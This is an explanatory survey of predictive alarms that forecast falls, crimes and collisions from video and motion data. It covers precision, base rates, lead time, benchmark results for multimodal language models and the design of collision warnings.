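# Acting on forecasts: predictive models that trigger security and safety alarms

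## What a forecast-driven alarm is and how its errors are counted

A forecast-driven alarm is an alarm or automatic action triggered by a prediction of an event, before anyone has observed it. For example, a model might estimate that a patient is about to fall, two cars are about to collide, a bearing is about to fail or someone is about to commit a crime. A smoke detector, by contrast, responds to smoke already in the room. Engineers have built forecast-driven alarms for hospitals, vehicles, factories and police forces, and much the same arithmetic applies to all of them.

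A forecast-driven alarm gives people time to act before harm occurs, so a nurse can steady a patient who has not yet fallen. But people and machines are then acting on an estimate. They need to know whether the forecast is right, when it should trigger action, and whether the action helps. They also need a way to judge this afterwards, when a successful response leaves no event to observe.

### From the camera to the record

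A camera on the ceiling of a hospital room might be used to warn nurses before a patient falls. Software finds each person in each video frame and reduces the body to a skeleton, a set of joint coordinates. Islam, Al-Hammouri and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction*, tracked 33 points on the body and cut the video into windows of 90 frames, or three seconds.

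A neural network computes a score between 0 and 1 from each window, representing the probability of a fall a set time ahead. The network of Islam and colleagues combines the movement of the joints with 45 measures of posture and balance, such as the position of the body's centre of mass. *Anticipatory Fall Detection in Humans with Hybrid Directed Graph Neural Networks* (Cho, Solak and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to extrapolate the skeleton up to half a second into the future and another to classify the extrapolated pose as stable, transient or falling. At half a second ahead, this gave the right class 89.4% of the time, against 76.4% for a single network that predicted the future label directly from present poses. Such accuracy figures do not show whether a model's scores are calibrated, meaning that a fall follows one in five of the windows scored 0.2.

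A score triggers an alarm only when it reaches a threshold, which someone has to choose. Sometimes that choice is easy to overlook. The system in *Computationally efficient non-Intrusive pre-impact fall detection system* (Jesudhas, Raghuveera and Jeyaraj, 2025) has one output for "fall" and one for "no fall" and takes the larger, which amounts to a threshold of 50%.

The next step is the response. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a Korean hospital ward in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*. In that ward, an alert goes to the nurses' station and the video of the patient's room expands on the screen. A nurse looks at the video and walks to the bedside if the patient needs help. The last step is the record, which consists of a log of alarms and a note in the patient's file if the patient fell.

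Each step between sensing a fall and responding to it takes time. *Stereo Vision-Based Fall Prediction and Detection using Human Pose Estimation* (Ramesh, Rathika and colleagues, 2026) used a camera running at 60 frames per second, but its small on-site computer processed at most 4.5 frames per second, leaving more than a fifth of a second between results. Islam and colleagues cite an average of 583 milliseconds from loss of balance to impact in real falls. A wearable airbag might inflate in that time, but a nurse could not cross a room. A warning meant for a nurse therefore has to be triggered by something earlier, such as a confused patient starting to climb out of bed.

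### Detection and anticipation

Detection means identifying an event that is happening now, while anticipation means predicting whether one will happen within a stated period from now. *A Unified Score Matching Paradigm for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference precisely by how video frames are labelled. For detection, a frame gets the label 1 if something abnormal is happening in it. For anticipation, a frame gets the label 1 if anything abnormal happens in any of the next α frames, where α is the horizon. A frame in the middle of an incident therefore also gets a 1 for anticipation, so a model that only recognises incidents in progress still gets some credit for anticipating them.

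A system's name is not a reliable guide to whether it forecasts falls or detects them. Ramesh and colleagues call their system "fall prediction and detection", but its last stage sorts observed poses into falls and non-falls. The Korean system sends an alert when a patient is lying or sitting on the floor, squatting, or bending at the waist. A patient who is lying or sitting on the floor has often already fallen. An alert then can shorten the time the patient spends on the floor, but it cannot prevent the fall.

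The horizon is how far ahead the forecast looks, and the lead time is the time between the alarm and the event. A forecast with a five-second horizon only places the event somewhere within the next five seconds, so the lead time may be anything from five seconds to almost nothing. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a set of 740 test videos, marks the first frame in which a viewer could see danger coming and the frame in which the accident begins. A warning counts as valid only if it comes after the danger is visible and at least one second before the accident. In one video, an infant starts to climb a crib rail about eight seconds before going over it, which leaves about seven seconds for a valid warning. In another, a car ahead brakes 1.5 seconds before a cyclist is hit, which leaves half a second.

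Forecasts are less accurate at longer lead times. Jesudhas and colleagues measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall (both defined below), and found that it was 0.93 at 0.1 seconds before impact, 0.88 at 0.5 seconds and 0.69 at 0.8 seconds.

### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of real events that an alarm preceded. Precision is the share of alarms after which the predicted event occurred, or would have occurred if nobody had intervened. A false alarm is an alarm for an event that would not have occurred within the horizon even without intervention. A false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by some count of opportunities for them.

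*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017), an article for managers of US defence programmes, sorts these measures by who looks at them. Developers test on items whose true state they know, and they watch recall and the false-alarm rate. Operators notice precision because they answer the alarms. In Cazares's example, an imaginary cargo scanner checks 10,100 items, 100 of which hold a threat. It catches 90 threats and wrongly flags 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. The developer sees 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, while the operator opens 590 items to find 90 threats, a precision of 15%.

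A false-alarm rate means little without its denominator. Packages can be counted, but the number of "safe windows" in a day of video depends on how an engineer divides the recording. Zhao and colleagues estimate running costs using back-to-back three-second windows, which give 28,800 a day. In their tests, however, a new window starts every 0.3 seconds. That would make 288,000 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% of windows would mean ten times as many alarms. Their main false-alarm rate is instead the share of safe clips with at least one warning. Claude Opus 4.7 gave at least one false warning on 81.9% of ordinary driving clips, and averaged 38.9 false warnings per clip.

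### An alarm with no event after it

Suppose the alarm sounds at 14:03, a nurse walks in, and nobody falls. The forecast may have been wrong, and the patient was only reaching for a glass of water. The alarm may have come too early, and the patient was going to fall, but well after the horizon had passed and the nurse had left. Or the nurse may have caught the patient's arm and prevented the fall. Under the definitions above, the wrong forecast and the early alarm are false alarms and the prevented fall is a success, but in all three cases the log shows an alarm and no fall.

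*Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of two bed-exit alarms on a delirium ward in Basel. One used a pressure mat on the floor and the other a radar sensor on the ceiling to warn nurses when a patient was leaving the bed. Such a warning is a crude forecast, based on the assumption that a patient who gets up may fall.

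| | Contact mat | Ceiling radar |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-days | 753 | 1,046 |
| Warnings | 9,228 | 10,209 |
| Bed-exit falls per 1,000 patient-days | 22.6 | 11.5 |
| Warnings per recorded fall (calculated) | about 540 | about 850 |

Patients in the radar rooms fell about half as often as those in the mat rooms. The trial does not settle how much the radar helped, because bed availability, not chance, decided who got which room, and there were only 29 recorded falls in all. If a warning counted as correct only when a fall was recorded, the mat would rank first, because fewer of its warnings were followed by no fall. The trial therefore does show that a device can look worse because it prevents falls. Research assistants used thermal recordings to check whether a patient had fallen, but the recordings could not show whether a patient would have fallen without the nurse. The same ambiguity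 later enters the data engineers use to retrain such models.

### What a low base rate does to precision

The base rate is the share of windows in which the event would occur if nobody intervened. Call it p, call recall R, and let F be the false-alarm rate per safe window. Out of N windows, pN are dangerous and the alarm sounds in R × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are safe, and it sounds in F × (1 − p)N of those. Precision is the first group of alarms divided by all alarms:

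precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The ward camera, for example, yields 28,800 windows a day. We assume that 1 in 10,000 windows is dangerous, recall is 90%, and the alarm sounds in 1% of safe windows.

- Dangerous windows: 2.88 a day, of which the alarm catches about 2.6.
- Safe windows: about 28,797 a day, of which 1%, or about 288, set off a false alarm.
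- Precision: 2.6 out of roughly 290.6, or about 0.9%.

That is a false alarm every five minutes from a system with respectable test results. Some would arrive in bursts, because a patient who sits oddly for a minute affects twenty windows. A sensible design would merge each burst into one alert, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more likely to be right.

Overall accuracy hides all this, because an alarm that never sounded would be correct in 99.99% of windows. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) also points out this problem. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 1%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would increase it to about 8%. For half of all alarms to be right, the system could raise only one false alarm in about 11,000 safe windows.

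Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a small network that produces a million log entries a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. If a system flagged all 20 and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 of the other entries, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the ability to detect intrusions, limits how well such a system can perform.

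The formula also explains why a model rarely matches its test-set precision in use. Jesudhas and colleagues report 93% precision for predicting falls half a second ahead, with 72% recall and 2% of non-fall clips wrongly flagged. Those figures are consistent only if about a quarter of the test clips were falls. If only 1 in 10,000 clips were a fall, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.4%.

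The figure of 1 in 10,000 overstates how often dangerous windows occur. In the records that Lee and colleagues used from before the cameras were installed, patients fell 1.286 times per 1,000 patient-days, or about once every five months in a full five-bed room. If each fall has one dangerous window, then one window in 4.5 million is dangerous. With recall and the false-alarm rate unchanged, nurses would answer about 50,000 alarms for each correct one.

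### Moving the threshold

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. The table below shows the effect of doing this for the ward camera, with the same model in every row, under the simplifying assumption that the scores for safe windows and dangerous windows each follow a bell curve of the same width.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate (safe windows) | Recall | False alarms a day | Dangerous windows missed a day | Precision |
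|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 98% | 1,440 | 0.07 | 0.2% |
| As above | 1% | 90% | 288 | 0.3 | 0.9% |
| High | 0.1% | 70% | 29 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Very high | 0.01% | 46% | 3 | 1.6 | 31% |

Precision improves a great deal, but the alarm misses more than half of the danger. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) likewise argues that the precision of systems that flag suspects approaches 100% only as the number of flags approaches zero. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, and getting onto a better curve takes a better score, from a better model or better sensors. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, drew a version for cars that plots unnecessary alerts against collisions and includes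 how drivers react, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which doesn't depend on a particular threshold or on the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds that the major validation studies of risk scores for defendants awaiting trial typically report AUC but rarely precision at the threshold courts use.

The trade-off between misses and false alarms can be worse than the table suggests when timing is also considered. Zhao and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose AI models that accept video, and the models that caught more accidents also tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of 0.64). The extra warnings from the more sensitive models mostly came before any danger was visible. Depending on the model, the first warning was well timed in 9% to 31% of accident videos.

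## Forecasting danger from video

A forecast-driven alarm compares a score with a threshold, and researchers compute that score from video in four main ways. Some models predict the next frame and use the prediction error as the score. Others score the next few seconds as a whole. World models forecast abstract features of the scene instead of its pixels, and multimodal language models process the video stream and write warnings. The alarm can use a score only if it is available before the event. The score should also depend on what people are doing, but several models respond largely to the location.

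### Predicting the next frame

Surveillance cameras record few crimes and accidents, so normal events greatly outnumber anomalies in many datasets, as *Forward Consistency Learning with Gated Context Aggregation for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes. Many researchers therefore train a model on normal video alone and treat any departure from it, such as a fight or a truck on a footpath, as an anomaly. In *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection* (2018), Wen Liu and three colleagues proposed one such method, and a lot of later work builds on it.

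The network sees a few consecutive frames of normal video and predicts the next one, and training shrinks the gap between the prediction and the real frame. In use, the network makes the same prediction for every new frame. It should do well on people walking and badly on people fighting, because it has never seen a fight. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A New Comprehensive Benchmark for Semi-supervised Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation*, define the score at time t as

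s(t) = ‖f(t) − f̂(t)‖² + λ|f(t) − f̂(t)|

f(t) is the frame the camera recorded and f̂(t) is the predicted one. The first term measures the squared differences between their pixels, the second measures the absolute differences, and λ is the weight of the second term.

The formula contains f(t), so the system cannot compute the score until the camera has recorded that frame. Suppose two men are talking and one throws a punch. The network predicts from the earlier frames that they will still be talking, so the error stays low until the fist moves, and then it jumps. The alarm is a fast detector because it responds when the network's forecast fails. It can warn of harm beforehand only when something unusual comes first, such as a man climbing a railing before he falls.

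A large error doesn't always mean danger, either. Cao, Liang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper supplied the definitions of detection and anticipation above, note that these models tend to flag things that merely look unusual. Published scores may also depend on video recorded much later than the moment being scored. In their detection tests, they rescale the scores so that the lowest in a test video becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A live camera's highest score of the day is unknown until the day is over, so a live alarm could not use a threshold on that scale.

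### Scoring the next few seconds

Cao, Lu and colleagues built the first dataset for anticipating anomalies, NWPU Campus, from 16 hours of video recorded at 43 outdoor spots on a university campus. The 305 training videos contain only normal events. Of the 242 test videos, 124 contain anomalies of 28 kinds, from bag snatching to illegal U-turns. Volunteers acted out most of the anomalies and performed harmless look-alikes, such as walking up to a fence and leaving. The recordings include the run-up to each anomaly, so a viewer can see a car drift left before it makes a forbidden turn.

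The technical difficulty is that the future frame doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing to compare a prediction with. The 2023 method gets around this by predicting forwards and then backwards:

1. A forward network extrapolates the next frames from the observed ones.
2. A backward network takes those imagined frames, together with some recent real ones, and reconstructs an earlier frame.
3. The camera did record that earlier frame, so the error is available at once.
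4. The largest error across the window becomes the score.

The reasoning is that a poor prediction of the future should lead to a poor reconstruction of the past. This score uses nothing recorded after time t, so an alarm could use it. The backward step helped only a little. At a three-second horizon, it raised the AUC from 62.5% to 64.0%, where 50% is chance.

Cao, Liang and colleagues use a different technique, score matching. The score is the gradient of the log of the probability density, ∇ log p(x), which can be pictured as an arrow pointing from a clip towards more typical clips. To learn these arrows, the researchers add random noise to normal clips and train a network to remove it. For noise of size σ, the correct arrow from a noisy clip x̃ to the clean clip x is −(x̃ − x)/σ². The more unusual a clip is, the longer its arrow should be.

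Arrows also shrink to nothing at any local peak of the density, however small, so some anomalies would go unnoticed. The researchers therefore add a small second branch to the network and train it to copy the first on normal video. On familiar input the two branches agree, and on unfamiliar input they drift apart. The anomaly score at each noise level is

score = ‖s(x̃)‖ / PSNR

The numerator is the length of the arrow. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely the outputs of the two branches match, so disagreement between them also raises the score. The final score is the highest value across the future window, averaged over the noise levels.

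| AUC on NWPU Campus (%) | 0.5 s ahead | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward prediction (2023) | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| Score matching (2026) | 71.3 | 71.1 | 70.2 | 69.1 |
| Four human volunteers | – | – | – | 90.4 |

An AUC of 69.1% means that, given one frame followed by an anomaly within three seconds and one that is not, the model scores the first higher about 69% of the time. The volunteers' 90.4% suggests that the videos contain many visible cues the models miss.

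The model's AUC falls surprisingly little, by 2.2 points, while the horizon grows sixfold. The labelling may explain this because, as the previous section noted, frames in the middle of an incident also count as positive cases for anticipation. The test set has 65,266 abnormal frames, at 25 frames per second. If each of the 124 videos holds one incident, a half-second horizon adds about 12 earlier frames per incident, or roughly 1,500 in all. Only about 2% of the positive frames would then come before the incident starts. At three seconds, the share rises to about 12%. The AUC therefore mostly measures how well a model recognises incidents in progress, a task on which the same framework scores 76.9%.

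The 2026 score may also not be available in time. Cao, Liang and colleagues say their method works without future frames, but their written procedure lists the future clip among its inputs and adds the network's correction to a noisy copy of it. If followed literally, the procedure could not produce a score until the camera had recorded that clip. The code that produced the results may work differently, so anyone building an alarm on this method would need to check it first.

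### Forecasting features instead of pixels

Many changes between video frames, such as flickering light or moving leaves, are unpredictable and irrelevant to danger. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, can ignore such detail by forecasting features, which are lists of numbers that summarise patches of the video. In *Latent Clarity*, Ibn Samad (2026) built a system called PULS on V-JEPA 2, an existing world model of this kind.

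PULS takes 16 frames, about a second of video. V-JEPA 2 converts them into features and forecasts the features of the second half from those of the first. A second network translates the first half and the forecast into a point in the space where a language model represents the meaning of text. A third, much smaller network refines this point. PULS then compares it with descriptions of 14 categories, 13 of them crimes or accidents and one normal, and picks the closest.

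To measure lead time, Ibn Samad used 561 surveillance videos from the UCF-Crime collection with known incident start times. PULS had to name the incident's category from a window of video that ended when the incident started or up to five seconds before. The test compared an ungated version that answered every time, a gated version that answered only when the video had just departed from the forecast, and a context-only control that received the first half of the window twice, with no forecast.

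| Window ends | Ungated | Gated | Context-only | Gate opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 31.9% | 37.0% | 33.3% | 108 of 561 |
| 0.5 s before | 32.9% | 36.5% | 27.6% | 123 of 554 |
| 1 s before | 33.3% | 35.9% | 30.2% | 106 of 544 |
| 1.5 s before | 34.4% | 34.6% | 31.9% | 113 of 541 |
| 2 s before | 32.5% | 29.3% | 26.7% | 116 of 538 |
| 3 s before | 32.8% | – | – | 0 of 528 |
| 5 s before | 33.5% | – | – | 0 of 508 |

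An accuracy of 33% is well above the 7% or so expected from guessing. However, the ungated version did as well five seconds before the incident as at its start. If it were detecting the build-up to a crime, it should improve as the crime approaches. Ibn Samad concludes that it recognises the scene. For example, it could associate a shop aisle with shoplifting whether or not anyone is about to steal.

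Other detectors have the same weakness. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, trained one on video in which some places appeared only with normal events and others only with abnormal ones. Its AUC was 94.6% in new places, but fell to 16.4%, far worse than chance, when they tested it in the training places and swapped which ones had the abnormal events. They also took still frames from the abnormal training videos in UCF-Crime and used a video generator to continue them peacefully, for instance with people walking where the original showed an assault. One detector's false-alarm rate was 0.5% on normal footage and 56% on these clips. Artefacts of the generator might account for some of that difference, but the swapped-places experiment used only real video.

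PULS's gate is meant to filter out scene recognition. It compares the forecast for the second half of the window with the features observed there, and it opens if the difference is more than two standard deviations above a calm baseline. Because both halves come from the same window, the comparison is available as soon as the window ends, even if that is half a second before a crime. But PULS therefore forecasts only the latest half-second of existing video and never projects the scene beyond the end of the window.

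A live system could not compute the baseline, because Ibn Samad took it from the windows three and five seconds before the onset, and nobody watching a live camera knows when the onset will be. An engineer could use a running average of recent footage instead, but that would be a different gate with an untested error rate.

The baseline also undermines one of the paper's main arguments. Ibn Samad treats the zeros at three and five seconds as evidence that PULS responds to real build-up and not to calm scenes. But the zeros suggest that each video supplies its own baseline. If so, the baseline consists of those same two windows. Neither of two numbers can be more than one standard deviation above their average, so the gate could not have opened there whatever the video showed.

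If surprise were random noise that followed a bell curve and didn't rise before a crime, a new window would exceed a two-window baseline about 17% or 23% of the time, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. In the other rows, the gate opened in 19% to 22% of windows, with no upward trend towards the onset. This suggests that the gate selected windows more or less at random.

The gated version's lead over the context-only control peaked at 8.9 percentage points half a second before onset, or 45 correct answers against 34 out of 123. Ibn Samad's significance test shuffled the category labels, so it shows only that the gated version beats guessing, which scene recognition would also do. The control may also have been at a disadvantage, because the sharpening network was trained only on forecasts. When Ibn Samad gave the network real observed features, its accuracy on one question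 fell to 7.3%, so a duplicated first half may have lowered its accuracy too.

Half a second is also close to the limit of the labels' precision. Liu and colleagues had several people independently mark the start of each incident in UCF-Crime, and the median standard deviation of the marked times was 0.5 seconds. A window that ends half a second before the labelled onset could therefore include what another person would judge to be the start of the crime.

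PULS may still anticipate some incidents. It beat the control at all five distances, and did so again, by up to 4.5 points, on a second dataset without retraining. But even if every correct gated answer were a true forecast, PULS would have named the coming incident half a second ahead in only 45 of 554 videos, or 8%. The lead-time test can't provide a false-alarm rate because every video in it contained an incident.

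### Asking a language model to watch

Multimodal language models accept images as well as text and can describe a hazard without special training. PaSBench-Video, a June 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tests whether they can also warn of one in time. It has 481 videos of situations that lead to an accident and 259 of safe ones. The driving and home videos are real, while the 79 accident videos from healthcare and industry come from a video generator.

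The model receives each three-second window of video along with its own running summary of what came before. It outputs whether to warn now, why, and what the person should do. The valid period for a warning ends one second before the accident. The researchers use four measures, each stricter than the one before. The table shows the results for two of the 13 models, with some overall figures calculated from the published breakdowns.

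| Measure | What counts as a success | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-Det | Any warning at least 1 s before the accident | 93.6% | 80.2% |
| Any-Hit | Any warning in the valid period | 81.1% | 74.6% |
| First-Hit | The first warning is in the valid period | 30.8% | 28.1% |
| First-Act | The first warning is also about the right hazard | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| False alarms | Safe clips with at least one warning | 82.6% | 46.7% |

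The 20.0% was the best strict score of any model. The models scored high on the looser measures because they warned so often that some warning was bound to fall in the valid period. Their first warning usually came too early, which explains the large drop between the second and third rows. Even when the first warning was well timed, it identified the real hazard only 57% of the time, on average across the models. In one case, the model warned about a turquoise bus when the hazard was a brown sedan pulling into the driver's lane.

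The correlation of 0.64 mentioned earlier, between catching accidents and raising false alarms, uses the strict measure. It suggests that the models differ mainly in how readily they warn, as if they were one system set to different thresholds. With only 13 models, the estimate is rough, and the data are compatible with values from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro and one other model to screen the candidate videos, and kept a video only if both rated the accident as predictable from what was visible. The benchmark may therefore favour hazards that Gemini can detect, which could inflate its lead.

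Some of the early warnings might be a result of how the clips were labeled. When the first sign of danger was ambiguous, the annotators chose the later frame, so a model that noticed a subtle sign would have been marked wrong. But real foresight can't explain most of the early warnings, because the same models warned about so many clips in which nothing went wrong.

Performance also depended heavily on the setting. In the home and fixed-camera videos, Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning correctly 56.2% of the time and raised false alarms on 22.7% of safe clips. On dashcam videos from one driving dataset, it timed the warning correctly only 6.2% of the time and had the 81.9% false-alarm rate given earlier. Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home tends to look unusual in itself, like open flames or a stranger at 2:30 in the morning, while ordinary traffic looks much like traffic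 just before a crash. A model would have to work out where each vehicle is heading to tell the two kinds of traffic apart.

Part of the gap in timing arises simply because danger is visible for longer in the home videos. In the smart-home videos, which make up most of the home group, it is visible for a median of 11.9 seconds before the accident, compared with 2.5 seconds in the dashcam videos. Excluding the final second, a badly timed warning could fall by luck within a window of nearly 11 seconds at home, but only about 1.5 seconds on the road. The longer window doesn't explain the difference in false alarms, which comes from safe clips.

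When the first warning came between the first sign of danger and the accident, it left a median of 1.7 seconds to act, and less than one second in 35% of cases. The benchmark does not count the model's response time. In May 2026 the fastest of the 13 models had a median response time of 3.5 seconds, so in live use a typical warning would have arrived after the accident. Watching one camera for a day would have cost up to about $12,000.

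Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so these results describe the models of spring 2026 and are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Faster and cheaper models would reduce response time and cost, but the same test would have to be run again to find out whether they also warn at the right moment and stay silent on safe clips.

### Rewarding a warning that comes first

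PaSBench-Video penalises late warnings, but most research on video anomalies uses measures that ignore timing. Liu and colleagues showed this by reordering the scores that a detector gave to the frames within each incident. One version put the highest scores at the start of the incident, as if the detector had reacted at once, and the other put them at the end. Both versions had an AUC of 0.900 and an average precision of 0.486, because these two common measures compare abnormal frames with normal ones regardless of where in the incident a frame lies.

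They propose a replacement that gives each detection a credit based on its position Δ, which runs from 0 at the start of the incident to 1 at the end:

credit = 1 / (1 + e^(7(2Δ − 1)))

A detection at the start earns almost full credit, one at the midpoint earns half, and one at the end earns almost none. On this measure the early version scored 0.783 and the late version 0.675. The measure also changed the ranking of real detectors. MGFN had mediocre results on the standard measures but came first among the methods trained with comparable labels because it reacted quickly.

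This measure rewards faster detection but not forecasting. The frames before an incident are still labelled "normal", so an alarm five seconds before a robbery counts as an error in the precision component. Standard AUC also penalizes early alarms. Ibn Samad gives this as one reason PULS reached an AUC of only 0.628 when tested as an ordinary detector on whole videos. But PULS also performed at or below chance on burglary and shoplifting, where movement reveals little.

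Relabelling the frames before an incident as positive, as NWPU Campus does, removes that penalty but leaves the incident itself in the test. *Guess Future Anomalies from Normalcy* (Majhi, Guermal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with AHB-F ("abnormal human behaviour forecasting"), a dataset of real-world videos. A model sees only normal frames and has to predict the abnormal behaviour that follows, over both short and long horizons, so it can't score by recognising a fight that has already begun. The paper's own model, which represents uncertainty about both the observed behaviour and its outcome, did better on this test than existing methods for predicting everyday actions.

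Forecasting further ahead is harder because what people are doing now is only weakly linked to what they will do later. Mérilleau, Majhi and colleagues, in *Denoise, Divide, Distill, and Predict (D3P)*, name this as one of three obstacles, along with cluttered scenes and a shortage of data. Their system first separates the movement of individual people and objects from that of the whole scene, and suppresses interactions that seem irrelevant. It then divides the future into chunks and predicts them in order, so that each prediction can build on the previous one. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods on AHB-F, with less computation.

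A model can still recognise the place when the incident is hidden from it, as PULS did. Testing for this requires safe videos from the same places, a control that is useful for auditing any forecast. In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) used a driving simulator to build such pairs for self-driving cars. In one clip, a child runs away from a parent near a road. In its twin, set in the same place, the child walks calmly beside the parent. The label changes to "abnormal" when the child's path diverges from the parent's, which may be well before any car has to brake. The 11 existing detectors they tested did worse on social situations like this than on anomalies of movement. The set is small, with 65 simulated anomaly clips across 15 types of situation, but it can expose a detector that relies only on the street's appearance, because that detector would give both clips in a pair the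 same score.

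## Forecasting collisions from motion

A collision alarm depends on a forecast of where each road user is heading. The simplest forecast assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. Dividing the distance between two objects by their closing speed gives the time to collision (TTC). Rules based on TTC are still the most common way to decide whether to issue a collision warning, according to *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning in Complex Scenarios* (2025).

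### How early a car has to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) towards a stopped vehicle and can brake at 0.9 g, which is hard braking on a dry road. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, or about 28 m. The car covers that distance in 1.3 seconds at its present speed, so it has to start braking before its time to collision (TTC) drops below 1.3 seconds.

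The TTC at which braking must start is v/2a, so it rises in proportion to speed. At 145 km/h it is 2.3 seconds, when the car is 92 m from the obstacle. A faster car has to act on a longer forecast, which is less certain because the vehicle ahead has more time to pull away or change lanes. It also has to recognise the obstacle from further away. Honda raised this problem in comments on *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A distant object covers fewer pixels in the camera image, so the system is more likely to mistake it for something else and brake unnecessarily.

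NHTSA replied that braking is worthwhile even when it starts too late to prevent the crash. Its example is a car that brakes at 0.7 g and detects obstacles only within 37 m, just enough to stop from 80 km/h. At 145 km/h, the car would need a longer forecast to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle, but braking would still slow it to 119 km/h before impact and reduce the estimated chance of a death from almost 20% to 6.8%.

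TTC is misleading when a car changes speed. If two cars are travelling 12 m apart at 80 km/h and the front one starts braking at a steady 0.5 g, the closing speed at that instant is zero, so TTC is infinite. One second later, the gap is 9.5 m and TTC is 1.9 seconds. But because the front car is still slowing, the cars will collide in 1.2 seconds unless the rear one brakes.

A constant-velocity model also predicts collisions that won't happen. In another of Honda's examples, a car approaches a left curve where another car is parked on the right side of the road. The model projects the moving car's path straight into the parked car, although the driver is about to follow the curve.

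### Several possible paths

A learned predictor can do better because engineers train it on recordings of how people and vehicles move. It takes the last few seconds of everyone's positions and outputs several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each path. Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb and the model gives these forecasts:

| Path | Probability | Chance of collision on that path | Contribution |
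|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the kerb | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Keeps walking | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| Runs across | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The collision probability is the sum of the last column, 10%. A system that used only the most likely path would predict no collision.

To estimate the chance of collision on each path, the software can simulate many small variations of the path and of the car's own motion, then calculate the share of simulations in which the two outlines overlap at any moment. It has to count each simulated path only once, because adding up the chances for each instant would count a single collision several times.

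This calculation fails if the true path isn't among the forecasts, which is more likely the further ahead the model predicts. In an example from *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025), a vehicle's predicted path was close to its real one at five seconds, but at seven seconds the prediction still went straight on while the vehicle had turned left.

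Engineers can allow for such errors by drawing a region around each predicted position. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) sets out one procedure:

1. Run the predictor on recordings it was not trained on, and measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions at each future step.
2. For each recording, keep only the largest error, across all steps and all road users.
3. Choose a radius that is at least as large as this error in, say, 90% of the recordings.
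4. Draw a circle of that radius around every predicted position, and plan a route that avoids the circles.

This is a form of conformal prediction, which a later section explains. Because step 2 keeps the largest error, the real path should stay inside the circles from start to finish in about 90% of new cases, if they resemble the recordings. But the circle for half a second ahead is as large as the one for five seconds ahead, even though the forecast is much more accurate at half a second. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) divides each error by a scale that can vary with the time ahead, which allows smaller regions for the near future.

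*CRISP* (2026) builds regions around the forecast joint positions of a person working beside a robot arm. A region can reveal a danger that a single predicted point does not. In one recorded collision, the wrist's predicted position 400 milliseconds ahead was outside the robot's warning zone, but the real wrist entered the zone, so a warning based only on the predicted point would not have triggered.

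Coverage is the share of real paths that stay inside their predicted regions. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), three methods came close to the 90% coverage target, but their regions differed greatly in size. One method drew a single box around every path a pedestrian might take, so if the pedestrian might pass a pillar on either side, the box included the pillar too. The paper's own method drew a separate region for each possible path, and the sides of the single box were typically two to three times as long as the sides of these regions. In one of five pedestrian scenes, however, another multi-path method produced smaller regions than the paper's method.

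Coverage doesn't measure how often a system would intervene needlessly. Suppose a car passes people on the pavement at a distance of 1.5 m, and the region around each person has a radius of 2 m. The regions may cover 90% of real paths, but each one overlaps the car's route, so the car would brake for everyone it passed. Coverage well above the target can indicate this problem. In the same paper's test on driving at speeds unlike those in the calibration data, coverage rose from 89.7% to 99.8%, which suggests that the regions were larger than necessary.

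Good coverage doesn't guarantee a safe response either. *Predictive Semantic Safety* points out that its guarantee applies only to the objects and moments included in the calculation, and that a robot may correctly predict where a person will be and still be unable to stop.

### Warning, then braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) first warns the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it adds braking force.

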